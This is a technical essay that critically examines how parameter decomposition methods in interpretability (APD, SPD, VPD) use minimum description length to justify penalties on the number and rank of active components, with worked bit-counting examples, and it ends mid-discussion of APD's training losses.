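# Description length in parameter decomposition: what it costs, in bits, to name the mechanisms a neural network uses

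## What is being described, and what does "description length" mean here?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network has learned. These methods split the network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. In a good decomposition, a few of these parts account for the network's output on any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods and motivates the search for few and simple parts with the minimum description length principle, a rule from statistics that ranks explanations by the number of bits it takes to write them down. Applying this principle requires specifying what the description contains, which code it uses and who reads it.

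### Weights, activations and the usual tools

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Training sets the network's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that then stay the same for every input. The network also computes a new set of numbers, called activations, for each input. A layer multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model that has about 67 million weights and passes vectors of 768 activations between its layers.

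The outer product of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the matrix $uv^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. Multiply an activation vector $a$ by this matrix and the result is $u\,(v \cdot a)$. It always points along $u$, and its size depends only on how far $a$ points along $v$. Such a matrix has rank one, and the rank of any matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Rank is therefore a rough gauge of how many separate things a matrix can do. (It is also a gauge of storage: a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a size that occurs in the model above, holds about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one piece of it takes 3,840.)

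Networks can represent more features of their input than they have dimensions, a phenomenon that goes by the name of superposition. The standard illustration is a toy model that has to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer,

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, trained a model with five input features and a middle layer of two dimensions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap. The model can tolerate this because few features occur at once and because the bias $b$ and the ReLU can remove small overlaps at the output. The rank-two matrix therefore handles five features, which neither its rows nor any two outer products would show.

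Most attempts to untangle superposition have worked on activations. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each input, it gives a short list of active features and their strengths. A transcoder is built similarly, but it predicts the activations that leave a layer from those that enter it, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to many layers at once. Bushnaq and colleagues credit these tools with advances in understanding what networks represent, but they object that the replacement has a different functional form from the original layer, which makes it hard to trace the explanation back to the weights that do the computing.

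### The two-part code

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. In the broad formulation of *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of that data. The oldest way to make this precise is a two-part code. One first writes down a hypothesis $H$, then writes down the data $D$ with the help of $H$, and one prefers the hypothesis that minimises

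$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where each $L$ is a length in bits. The first term has to be there because nobody can decode the second part without knowing $H$. The second term follows from a basic fact about codes: the best code for a source gives an outcome of probability $p$ a codeword of about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Common outcomes get short codewords, and Gallistel, in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the homely example of Morse code, in which the frequent letter "e" is a single dot.

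Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses a string of 10,000 binary digits, a fifth of them 1s, to show that a purely statistical regularity allows compression. If the hypothesis is a coin that lands on 1 with probability one fifth, each 1 takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits and each 0 takes $\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32$ bits, so the 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros take 7,219 bits together. To tell the reader which coin to assume, the sender also states the number of 1s, which is one of 10,001 possibilities and takes about 13 bits.

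| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data given the hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | about 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A coin with one fifth 1s | 13 | 7,219 | 7,232 |
| The exact string | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The last row is the overfitted explanation. It predicts the data perfectly and saves nothing, because all the bits have moved into the hypothesis.

Two features of the example carry over to neural networks. First, the total depends on which hypotheses the code can express. A string that repeats 0001 throughout takes over 8,100 bits to describe as flips of a biased coin, but a one-line computer program can print it. Second, $L(H)$ depends on the code for hypotheses. This is the weak point of the two-part scheme because, as Grünwald stresses, the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and very short under another. Someone who has already seen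 the string can design a code that represents it as the single digit 1. So we have to choose the code before looking at the data, and a description length is always relative to a stated code.

### Splitting the weights

Write all the weights of a trained network as one long vector $\theta^*$ with $N$ entries. A parameter decomposition is a set of $C$ vectors of the same length that satisfy

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c .$$

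Each $P_c$ is a parameter component, a full set of weights that could be loaded into the network's architecture and run. Most of those weights are zero if the component involves only a small part of the network. Braun and colleagues give several reasons for looking for mechanisms, meaning the steps of the learned algorithm, among vectors of this kind. The first is that whatever the network learns in training is stored in $\theta^*$, which is itself such a vector. The space also contains both the whole network and a vector of zeros that does nothing. Finally, a single vector can span many neurons, attention heads and layers. In their example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, and those weights still form one direction in the space of weights.

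The equation alone does not determine the components, because any $C-1$ vectors satisfy it if the last one is set to the original weights minus their sum. Braun and colleagues therefore ask for three properties. Faithfulness is the equation itself, which requires the components to sum to the original weights. This is stricter than requiring the same behaviour, since different weights can produce the same outputs. Minimality means that as few components as possible are active on each input. Simplicity means that each component contains as little computational machinery as possible, which they measure by adding up the ranks of its matrices.

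Minimality and simplicity trade off against each other, and a decomposition that has only one of them is not very useful. Treating the whole network as a single component gives a decomposition that is perfectly faithful and has exactly one active component on every input, but is useless. Dividing the weights into ever smaller pieces makes each piece very simple, but an account of any one output then has to include a great many of them. Braun and colleagues make the same complaint about a neuron-by-neuron description, which is accurate but needlessly long.

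The wish list also rests on two assumptions about the network. The first is that it does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. If it did, minimality could not help identify them. The second, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, is that the mechanisms combine by addition in weight space. This held approximately in their toy models, and they regard whether it holds for other networks as an empirical question.

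### What "active" means

Minimality counts active components, so the definition of "active" carries most of the weight. Give every component a switch $s_c(x)$ that equals 1 if the component is on the list for input $x$ and 0 if it is off the list. An obvious first definition keeps the listed components, deletes the rest, and asks for the same output:

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c s_c(x) P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*), \qquad \sum_c s_c(x) \ll C .$$

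Here $f(x \mid \theta)$ is the output on $x$ of a network with weights $\theta$. This tests a single altered network per input. The definition that Braun and colleagues settle on tests a whole region of them. Each component gets an "ablation curve" $\gamma_c(x,t)$, a multiplier that never turns back on its way from $\gamma_c(x,0) = 1$ to $\gamma_c(x,1) = s_c(x)$. (To ablate a component is to remove it or scale it down.) For every such set of curves and every $t$ between 0 and 1, the output must stay put:

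$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c \gamma_c(x,t)\, P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*).$$

A listed component starts and ends at 1, so it never moves. An unlisted component must fall from 1 to 0, but it can do so early or late, independently of the others. Together, the curves pass through every combination of partial and full removals of the unlisted components. With two unlisted components, the first definition requires checking only one corner of a square, while the stricter one requires checking the entire square.

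Suppose that on some input, component A raises the output by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so under the first definition neither has to be listed. Deleting either one alone shifts the output by 3, so under the stricter definition both must be listed. Without the stricter definition, short lists of fictitious mechanisms would be accepted.

In the toy model of superposition, the strict test succeeds on some inputs. Let component $j$ be column $w_j$ of the matrix $W$, with the bias kept fixed, and suppose only the third feature is present. Output $j$, before the ReLU, is then $(w_j \cdot w_3)\,x_3 + b_j$. Scaling component $j$ by a number $m$ between 0 and 1 changes this to $m\,(w_j \cdot w_3)\,x_3 + b_j$, which lies between $b_j$ and the old value. If both of those are zero or below, the ReLU returns zero for every $m$. The third output does not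 involve the other columns. The list for this input then has one entry, component 3, even though the five columns overlap in the middle layer.

The definition applies to a whole list of components, not to each component separately, and a network with backups can have more than one valid list. If either of two components is enough to saturate an output, a list that includes only one of them passes the test, whichever one it is. Minimality requires a short list but doesn't determine which one. The sign $\approx$ also implies a tolerance, which is unavoidable under superposition because unused components usually contribute a little noise.

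Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replace the on-off switch with a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The permitted multipliers for a component are

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\, r_c, \qquad r_c \in [0,1],$$

and the output must survive every choice of the numbers $r_c$. At $g_c = 1$ the multiplier can only be 1, and at $g_c = 0$ it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the two ends of the scale reproduce the strict definition.

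### From APD to VPD

Nobody can run this test in full. In the 67-million-weight language model, 9,972 pieces matter on at least some inputs, and an average of 205 are active at any one position in a text. Even ignoring partial removals, there are about $2^{9767}$ combinations to try at a typical position. The three main methods differ largely in how they avoid trying them all.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input, and trains the highest-scoring few to reproduce the network's output by themselves. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) uses subcomponents that need less compute, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. It trains a function to predict their causal importance while scaling down the unimportant ones by random amounts. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, May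 2026) also searches for the permitted combination of removals that does the most damage, and penalizes subcomponents that are active often.

Between SPD and VPD, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers, the architecture behind language models, and tried it on a toy model and on two sentences in GPT-2-small. The framework has changed little since. APD had three requirements and VPD has four, because Bushnaq and colleagues count the removal test as a separate requirement, "mechanistic faithfulness". *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the same four and applies them to a chosen subset of the data to save computing power.

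Local loss landscape decomposition, introduced by Chrisman and colleagues, is a related method outside this line of work. It also looks for low-rank directions in weight space, only a few of which are needed for each input. Its directions have to reconstruct a gradient, but they do not have to sum to the network's weights. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most quickly alter the distance between the output on one input and a reference output.

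### The message and its reader

The description is of one run of the network on one input. A sender has watched the network process $x$, and a receiver has the same input, the same architecture and the complete dictionary of components $P_1, \dots, P_C$. The sender transmits the list of components that were active. The receiver adds up those components, runs the network with the sum as its parameters, and gets almost exactly the original output.

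The list identifies which parts of the network produced the output. The receiver doesn't need it to compute that output, because the components sum to $\theta^*$, and a receiver who holds all of them can add them up and run the original network without receiving any bits. The accounting of Braun and colleagues fits this reading of the list, since they encode the components' attributions (their estimated effects on the output). Most of these should be zero, and each remaining entry takes some bits to identify the component and more to give its state.

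That is a looser use of description length than in the coin example, where the string was fixed before anybody proposed a hypothesis. Here the list exists only relative to a decomposition, so a new dictionary changes the data as well as the code. The dictionary serves as the hypothesis, but Braun and colleagues' total for each input leaves out the bits needed to state the dictionary. They add a separate penalty for unfaithfulness instead. Leaving out those bits is fairly harmless if the dictionary stays the same size while the number of inputs grows, because they become negligible per input. It is not harmless if the dictionary can grow with the data.

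Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD's message slightly differently, as the indices of the causally important subcomponents "and the parameter subcomponents themselves". Read literally, this description counts the bits for part of the dictionary again on every input, so the message does not always have the same contents, even within this small literature.

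## How are the number and rank of active mechanisms converted into bits?

Braun and colleagues derive their formula by comparing several ways to encode the attributions $A_1(x), \dots, A_C(x)$, which estimate each component's effect on the output. The counting is simple and mostly correct, but the step that makes the length of the message depend on rank is weak.

### Leaving out the zeros

The derivation starts with the simplest networks, in which each component is one rank-one matrix in one layer. The simplest message is a dense code, which lists all $C$ attributions in order and takes $C\alpha$ bits if each is rounded to $\alpha$ bits. With a dictionary of 1,024 components and 8 bits per attribution (enough for 256 values), that is 8,192 bits per input, nearly all of which encode zeros in a good decomposition.

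The sparse code leaves out the zeros. Since an attribution then no longer has a fixed place in the message, it needs a label, and telling 1,024 components apart takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. One active component therefore costs 10 bits for its index and 8 for its attribution, 18 in all. The whole message takes

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} \|A_c(x)\|_0 \,\big(\alpha + \log_2 C\big) \text{ bits},$$

where $\|A_c(x)\|_0$ equals 1 if the attribution is non-zero and 0 if it is zero. Twenty active components cost 360 bits. The sparse code stays shorter than the dense one as long as no more than 455 of the 1,024 components are active.

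Every active component takes the same number of bits here, so the shortest message is the one with the fewest active components. This is the whole argument for minimality, and it is sound when all components take equal numbers of bits. It also applies to the rank-one subcomponents of SPD and VPD, because their number equals the sum of their ranks until they are grouped. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that finding anything larger in SPD takes a separate clustering step.

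An attribution estimated from gradients is rarely exactly zero, so the sender needs a cut-off. Rounding provides one, because anything smaller than half a rounding step becomes zero. But a higher $\alpha$ then lengthens both the list and each entry, while the formula treats precision and the number of entries as unrelated.

### One index for several pieces

Some mechanisms probably need a rank higher than one. Lee Sharkey, the last author of the APD paper, gave the example of the days of the week when he discussed APD with Filan in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Language models appear to represent the days as points in order around a circle, which lies in a plane. A matrix that rotates this circle, so that Monday moves to where Tuesday was, has to act on two dimensions and therefore has rank two.

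Braun and colleagues treat a rank-two matrix as two rank-one matrices that are always active together. In their comparison, describing the two matrices as separate components takes two indices and two attributions, or $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits, while describing them as a single component takes one index and two attributions, or $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits. In the running example, the description takes 36 bits with two components and 26 bits with one.

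The 10 bits saved are exactly one index. The second index was redundant because anyone who knows that the first piece is active already knows that the second one is. A component made of $r$ such pieces saves $(r-1)\log_2 C$ bits, so grouping five of them brings the cost from 90 bits down to 50. The bits spent on attributions are the same either way. (Grouping also shortens the dictionary, but going from 1,024 entries to 1,023 changes each index by about a thousandth of a bit.)

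Allowing both kinds of entry gives what Braun and colleagues call a mixed coding scheme. A component may have any rank and may reach into several layers, so its rank is the sum of the ranks of its matrices, $\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})$, where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in matrix $l$. The description length is

$$L(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \Big[\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big].$$

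Since $\log_2 C$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every component, they can move outside the sum:

$$L(x) = \log_2 C \cdot \big(\text{number of active components}\big) + \alpha \cdot \big(\text{total rank of active components}\big).$$

The left-hand term is minimality and the right-hand term is simplicity. Suppose an input uses three components of rank one, one of rank two and one of rank four. These five components have a total rank of nine, so the message takes $5 \times 10 = 50$ index bits and $9 \times 8 = 72$ state bits, 122 in all. Nine separate rank-one entries would take 162 bits.

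In the example, one more active component adds as many bits as 1.25 more ranks, and doubling the dictionary adds one bit to each index. The index can't become very long, because Braun and colleagues expect the number of components to stay below roughly the number of parameters in the network. For a model with 67 million parameters, that would limit each index to about 26 bits.

### What the precision setting controls

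The index term favors merging components, the rank term favors splitting them, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. At $\alpha = 0$ only indices add bits, so everything merges into one component, the original network, whose index takes $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. As $\alpha$ grows, Braun and colleagues expect components to split until all of them have rank one. The exception is pieces that are always active together, which are worth merging at any finite $\alpha$ because merging them saves an index and adds no state bits. If pieces are active together only some of the time, whether to merge them depends on $\alpha$, since a merged component adds bits for its full rank even on inputs that use half of it.

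Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose 24 matrices of a language model. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so the undivided network has a total rank of up to 18,432. At 8 bits per rank, describing it as one component takes up to 147,456 bits for every position in a text. VPD splits the matrices into 9,972 subcomponents, of which 205 are active at a typical position. Each active subcomponent takes 13.3 bits for its index and 8 bits for its rank of one, so listing all 205 takes about 4,360 bits. The formula therefore strongly favours splitting this network up for any reasonable value of $\alpha$.

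Merging whatever always occurs together can give odd results, as Filan showed by imagining APD applied to a car. A speedometer and a steering wheel are both in use whenever the car is moving. Describing them together takes as much machinery as describing them separately but uses one fewer component, so they should come out as one mechanism. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which behaviour the decomposition has to explain. If the behaviour is getting someone from A to B, removing the speedometer hardly changes the trip. The engine and the brakes are easier to separate because the brakes do nothing for much of a trip. Both concluded that a decomposition can separate two mechanisms only if they are sometimes active separately in the data. In terms of bits, a second index is worth including only if it sometimes gives the receiver information that the first does not.

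### Does a rank-two component need two numbers?

The comparison of 36 bits with 26 assumes that a merged component still needs two attributions. Semendinger, a reader of the post that announced APD, could not see why the grouped pair should take $2\alpha$ bits and not $\alpha$ (*All of Alex Semendinger's Comments + Replies*). In the rank-one case, $\alpha$ bits store one scalar, $A_c(x)$. A rank-two component also has just one $A_c(x)$, which APD computes for the whole component. The argument for the sparse code does not depend on the component's internal structure.

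| What the message lists | Index bits | State bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rank-one component | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Two rank-one components | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| The same two as one component, with two attributions | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| The same two as one component, with one attribution | 10 | 8 | 18 |

If the last row is right, the length of the message is $\log_2 C + \alpha$ times the number of active components and does not depend on rank. Semendinger thought this mattered little. Description length would then justify minimality by itself, and one could add the sum of ranks as a separate and natural measure of simplicity, just as APD already adds faithfulness. The method would be somewhat less unified conceptually.

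Lucius Bushnaq, who developed the description-length framing for the APD paper, replied that the intention was to encode the attribution of each rank-one piece separately. He added that APD in effect calculates those separate attributions and sums them to get $A_c(x)$, but conceded that nothing in the method requires storing them. He then took Semendinger's objection further. If Bob calculates the attributions and sends them to Alice, and she only wants to know which components to switch on, she has no use for the separate numbers and Bob might as well add them up first. Bushnaq found it vaguely sensible that Alice would want several numbers for the state of a multidimensional object, but he couldn't say what she would do with them, except that it had to be something other than running her own sparser version of the network. He suggested, without settling on the idea, that she might be studying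 the causes of the network's outputs and leaving the heavy computation to Bob, so that she wants the shortest summary she can unpack with little computation.

The remark about summing holds for signed effects but not for attributions. APD estimates a component's effect on each output by multiplying the component's weights by the gradient and adding up the products, so the effects of the pieces add up to the effect of the component. To get the attribution, it then squares the effects, averages them over the outputs and takes the square root. Suppose a network has a single output, and two pieces of a component would change it by $+3$ and $-3$. Each piece has an attribution of 3, while the component has an attribution of 0. Alice can't recover the component's attribution from those of its pieces, because squaring has removed the signs, and she can't recover the pieces' attributions from the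 component's. Bob therefore has to choose between two messages that convey different information, and using the longer one, as the formula does, needs a justification.

### What the rank penalty can rest on

Under the shorter formula, each active component takes $\log_2 C + \alpha$ bits. The undivided network has one component, which is always active, so $\log_2 C$ is zero and the message is $\alpha = 8$ bits long. No other decomposition can have a shorter message, because any decomposition with an active component needs at least that many bits. Minimizing description length would then favor not decomposing the network at all. The rank term prevents this, so the argument for minimizing description length doesn't work without it.

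One can simply stipulate rank as a rough measure of how much each part does. Sharkey defended it to Filan in roughly this way, calling the sum of ranks a fairly reasonable way to measure computational machinery, though he said the team was "not fully happy" with it. On this view, the sum of ranks is a sensible preference, and $\alpha$ is the strength of that preference and no longer a number of bits.

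A better footing is available if the message changes. Suppose Alice wants to know what each active component did at its layer, and not how much it mattered in the end. A component whose matrix has rank $r$ turns the incoming activations $a$ into

$$P_{c,l}\,a = \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_k\,(v_k \cdot a).$$

Alice already has the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ from the dictionary, but she lacks the $r$ products $v_k \cdot a$. In general she needs all of them, because the result can lie anywhere in an $r$-dimensional space. For example, she can learn from one attribution that the calendar mechanism mattered, but that attribution may well be the same for Tuesday and Friday. With two coordinates, she can identify the day. If each product takes $\alpha$ bits, describing an active component takes exactly $\log_2 C + \alpha r$ bits, and summing over matrices gives the formula of Braun and colleagues.

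This version makes sense of Bushnaq's intuition about multidimensional objects, but it replaces attributions with a different quantity. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish the two in the VPD paper, where the "subcomponent activation" is the product $v \cdot a$ scaled by the length of $u$, and causal importance is a separate number. A subcomponent can have a large activation whose effect later layers suppress. A message in this style would list components chosen by causal importance and describe them by their activations. It would also need Bushnaq's condition that unpacking takes little computation, because otherwise Alice, who has the input and all the weights, could work out every activation herself.

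In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues reuse the formula when they group subcomponents into larger components, but they assign its two terms to different audiences. The first audience receives descriptions of a whole dataset, with the dictionary sent once and only indices after that. Each member of the second audience receives a description of a single input without a dictionary, so the message has to include the entries of the active matrices, and its length is proportional to their total rank. Here $\alpha$ expresses how much one cares about the second audience. Bushnaq and colleagues justify caring about both by assuming that longer causal accounts are harder to understand and that accounts which share components are easier to combine.

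This resolves the puzzle about Alice, since someone without a dictionary needs the matrices, but it is hard to take literally as a count of bits. A rank-one piece of a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 1,536 numbers, while a rank-one piece of one of the wider matrices in the same model has 3,840, two and a half times as many. At 16 bits per number, these pieces take about 25,000 and 61,000 bits, compared with 13 for an index. If $\alpha$ were that large, merging would shorten the description only for pieces that are almost never active apart. Also, no single person receives a message whose length is the sum of the two terms. The sum is a weighted compromise between two readers, and the weight is a matter of judgement.

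Among these accounts, a single message has the stated length only if it gives the components' activations. Adopting that account means giving up the attributions that the derivation started from.

### The cost of the dictionary

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete two-part code for neural networks. In this code, a more complex hypothesis is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description of the hypothesis. The APD formula does not make this comparison because it has no term for the dictionary.

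Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the dictionary because it only has to be described once, and for their model it is small enough to ignore. The 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many come from the wider matrices. At 16 bits per number, the dictionary takes at most 613 million bits. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, each with 64 passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 13 billion positions in total. Spread over those positions, the dictionary adds less than a twentieth of a bit to each, while the list of active subcomponents takes several thousand bits per position.

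The omission matters more for the choice between decompositions, because it removes most of the reason to keep the dictionary small. Filan raised this with Sharkey, using an example in which one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6. Each input needs only three components, but there are six altogether, and a decomposition in which both inputs share the same three would seem better. Sharkey agreed that a smaller total is better, and expected training to find shared components because it averages its updates over many inputs. The formula gives only a slightly longer description for the larger dictionary. Three indices into a dictionary of six take $3\log_2 6 \approx 7.8$ bits, and three indices into a dictionary of three take about 4.8. The difference is 3 bits per input, however large the additional components are. Whoever runs APD fixes $C$ before training starts, so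 even those 3 bits do not influence training.

### The cost of being slightly wrong

The listed components only approximate the original output. In a two-part code, the sender would also have to transmit a correction, which would be longer for a worse approximation. Braun and colleagues' idealised loss has no term for the length of this correction in bits, and their faithfulness penalty is in units of squared weights.

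An increase in a language model's loss can be converted into bits because the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Using slightly wrong probabilities to encode text makes the encoded text slightly longer, and the average excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VPD's language model has an average loss of 2.71 on held-out text. When Bushnaq and colleagues run it with only the subcomponents that have non-zero causal importance, the loss is 2.94. Dividing the difference by $\ln 2$ gives about 0.33 bits per token.

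Adding this number to the length of the list leads to an absurd result, because the total is shortest when the sender transmits no list and accepts the errors. The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so encoding the next token with no knowledge of it takes $\log_2 50{,}277 \approx 15.6$ bits. With the full network it takes 3.9 bits on average. The network therefore saves at most 11.7 bits per token on average, while listing a single active subcomponent takes over 21 bits with $\alpha = 8$. The list is evidently not a compressed form of the text, so some other criterion has to determine how much one more entry should improve accuracy.

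Filan argued to Sharkey that minimum description length should determine how many components a network has, just as it can determine whether a straight line or a cubic better describes a set of data. Sharkey replied that with continuous quantities one has to hold some fixed, such as the level of error, and ask how short the rest can be. Filan pointed out that a squared error can be read as a likelihood and so has a length in bits, and that one could find the right precision for the parameters by rounding them more and more coarsely until the network performs worse. Sharkey thought that this might at least give a good Pareto frontier, a set of decompositions none of which can improve on one measure without getting worse on another, but he doubted that there would be a single best decomposition.

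That seems right to me for the formula as it stands, as long as nobody has specified what Alice must reconstruct and how precisely. A two-part code has a single best answer only after someone has specified both.

### Frequent and rare components

The index term gives every component a label of the same length, which wastes bits if the network uses some components much more than others. A sender who knows how often each component is active can instead state whether each one is on or off, using codewords fitted to those frequencies.

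If a component is active on half of all inputs, encoding whether it is active takes 1 bit per input. Naming it with a 10-bit label whenever it is active takes an average of 5 bits per input. For a component active on one input in 1,024, both methods take about a hundredth of a bit per input. Braun and colleagues treat all the biases of a network as one component that is always active. Its label takes 10 bits on every input but gives the receiver no information, so a code that took frequency into account would use no bits for it.

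A list of labels also encodes their order, which has no meaning. There are far fewer ways to choose 205 subcomponents out of 9,972 than to list 205 of them in order. Naming the set takes about 1,440 bits, plus at most 14 to specify the set's size, while 205 separate indices take about 2,720. The APD formula thus overstates the bits needed for the indices by nearly a factor of two in this case, even before accounting for how common each subcomponent is.

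The formula also doesn't exploit the tendency of some components to occur together, except by merging them. A better code could keep them separate and give a component a short label when its usual companions are active and a long one otherwise. All of these savings would reduce the number of bits needed to describe frequent components. VPD's training penalty instead penalizes frequent components more, for a different reason related to the precision of their weights.

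### Rank depends on the layout of the layers

Even with an agreed message, rank is awkward to count. It does not depend on the choice of axes within a layer, but the formula adds up the ranks of separate matrices, each of which belongs to a particular layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the same computation can therefore receive a higher rank if a network spreads it over several layers.

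In many networks, including transformers, each layer adds its result to a running vector $x$. For example, a mechanism might add $u\,(v \cdot x)$ to this vector, with $u$ and $v$ at right angles. One network does this in a single layer, with the matrix $uv^\top$. Another does half of it in each of two layers, with the matrix $\tfrac{1}{2}uv^\top$ in both. The first of these layers changes $x$ only along $u$, which leaves $v \cdot x$ the same, so the second layer adds the same amount again and the final result is identical to the first network's. The mechanism has a total rank of one in the first network and two in the second. With the figures used above, it takes 18 bits to describe in the first and 26 in the second. If it were spread over ten layers, it would take 90.

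Literal rank is also sensitive to noise because, as Filan observed, any matrix with a little noise in it has full rank. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 8 state bits, but the same piece with imperceptible noise takes 6,144. In practice, APD trains on a smooth substitute for rank, which avoids this jump but does not remove the dependence on layers.

Braun and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, replacing rank with some version of the learning coefficient. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different parameter settings do the same thing. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of all the weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best. For small $\epsilon$ it behaves like

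$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Pointing to a region of that volume takes roughly $\lambda \log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits, so every halving of the tolerance costs about $\lambda$ more bits. Weights that can change freely without affecting the loss add nothing.

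Suppose the strength of the mechanism in the example can vary. One layer has one strength $w$, and a natural loss is $(w-1)^2$. The acceptable values form an interval whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which gives a learning coefficient of $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Two layers have two strengths, but only their sum matters, so the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. The acceptable values form a strip whose width is again proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the learning coefficient is still $\tfrac{1}{2}$, although the total rank has doubled.

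Urdshals and colleagues supply the link to description length that Braun and colleagues lacked. They prove that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by $\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$, plus a bounded term, for $n$ independent data points that the model can represent exactly. The code gives short descriptions to distributions that occupy a large volume of weight settings, because the sender can specify those weights less precisely. They also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated coefficient $\lambda$ tended to be less compressible, and when the weights were compressed by rounding, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. These results compare compressibility with an estimate, because the true coefficients of models that large are unknown.

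Using the learning coefficient in parameter decomposition would take further work, because the theorem is about a whole network on a whole distribution of data, while the formula needs a number for one component on the inputs that use it. Braun and colleagues have in mind a "weight-refined" variant, which looks at only part of the weights. Another problem is that the coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be stated, not how many coordinates describe what a component did on one input. It therefore belongs in a message that contains the components themselves, such as the one for readers without a dictionary. VPD did not adopt the coefficient; Bushnaq and colleagues kept rank-one pieces, added a penalty on frequent use, and listed a principled measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity as an open problem.

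## Do the losses that APD and SPD train on measure those bits?

Gradient descent cannot minimise the bit formula directly. It lowers a loss by adjusting every weight slightly, so it needs a loss that responds to small changes, and neither the number of active components nor their rank does. If a component's attribution falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the component is still active and the count stays the same. The count drops by one only when an attribution reaches exactly zero. Rank also changes in whole steps. Any matrix is a sum of outer products at right angles to each other, whose sizes are its singular values, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.01 has rank two, and it still has rank two if the smaller value shrinks to 0.0001.

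Both methods therefore train on smooth substitutes for the description length. SPD's penalty is close to a count of entries, from which the number of bits can be calculated. APD's losses approximate the description length less closely, and APD makes some errors in toy models that the bit formula would have ruled out.

### APD: a fixed number of components

APD begins each training step by estimating how much every component matters for every input. Braun and colleagues define the attribution of component $c$ as

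$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x \mid \theta^*) \cdot P_c\big)^2},$$

where $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs. This is the gradient estimate described earlier, and it takes only one run of the network and one gradient calculation per output.

However, the gradient gives only the slope at the original weights, and the formula is accurate only if that slope stays the same all the way to removal. Suppose two components each contribute 1 to an output that a later layer caps at 1. Their total of 2 is above the cap, so small changes have no effect, and the gradient and both attributions are zero. Yet removing both components takes the output from 1 to 0. Braun and colleagues expect errors like this in attention heads with a saturated softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions.

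In the bit formula, the attributions determine how many components are active, and that number is the thing to minimise. APD reverses this. Whoever runs it picks a number $k$ in advance, the $k$ components with the largest attributions count as active ($s_c(x) = 1$), and the network runs a second time with only their sum as its weights. The minimality loss compares the two runs:

$$M(x) = D\Big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\; f\big(x \,\big|\, \textstyle\sum_c s_c(x) P_c\big)\Big),$$

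where $D$ is a measure of distance such as the mean squared error. Despite its name, this loss measures an error in the output. The number of active components, which the index term of the bit formula multiplies by $\log_2 C$, is a constant here. Finding the most accurate account with $k$ parts is closely related to finding the account with the fewest parts at a given accuracy, so the swap is reasonable. But training cannot discover how many parts an input needs, because someone has already decided it.

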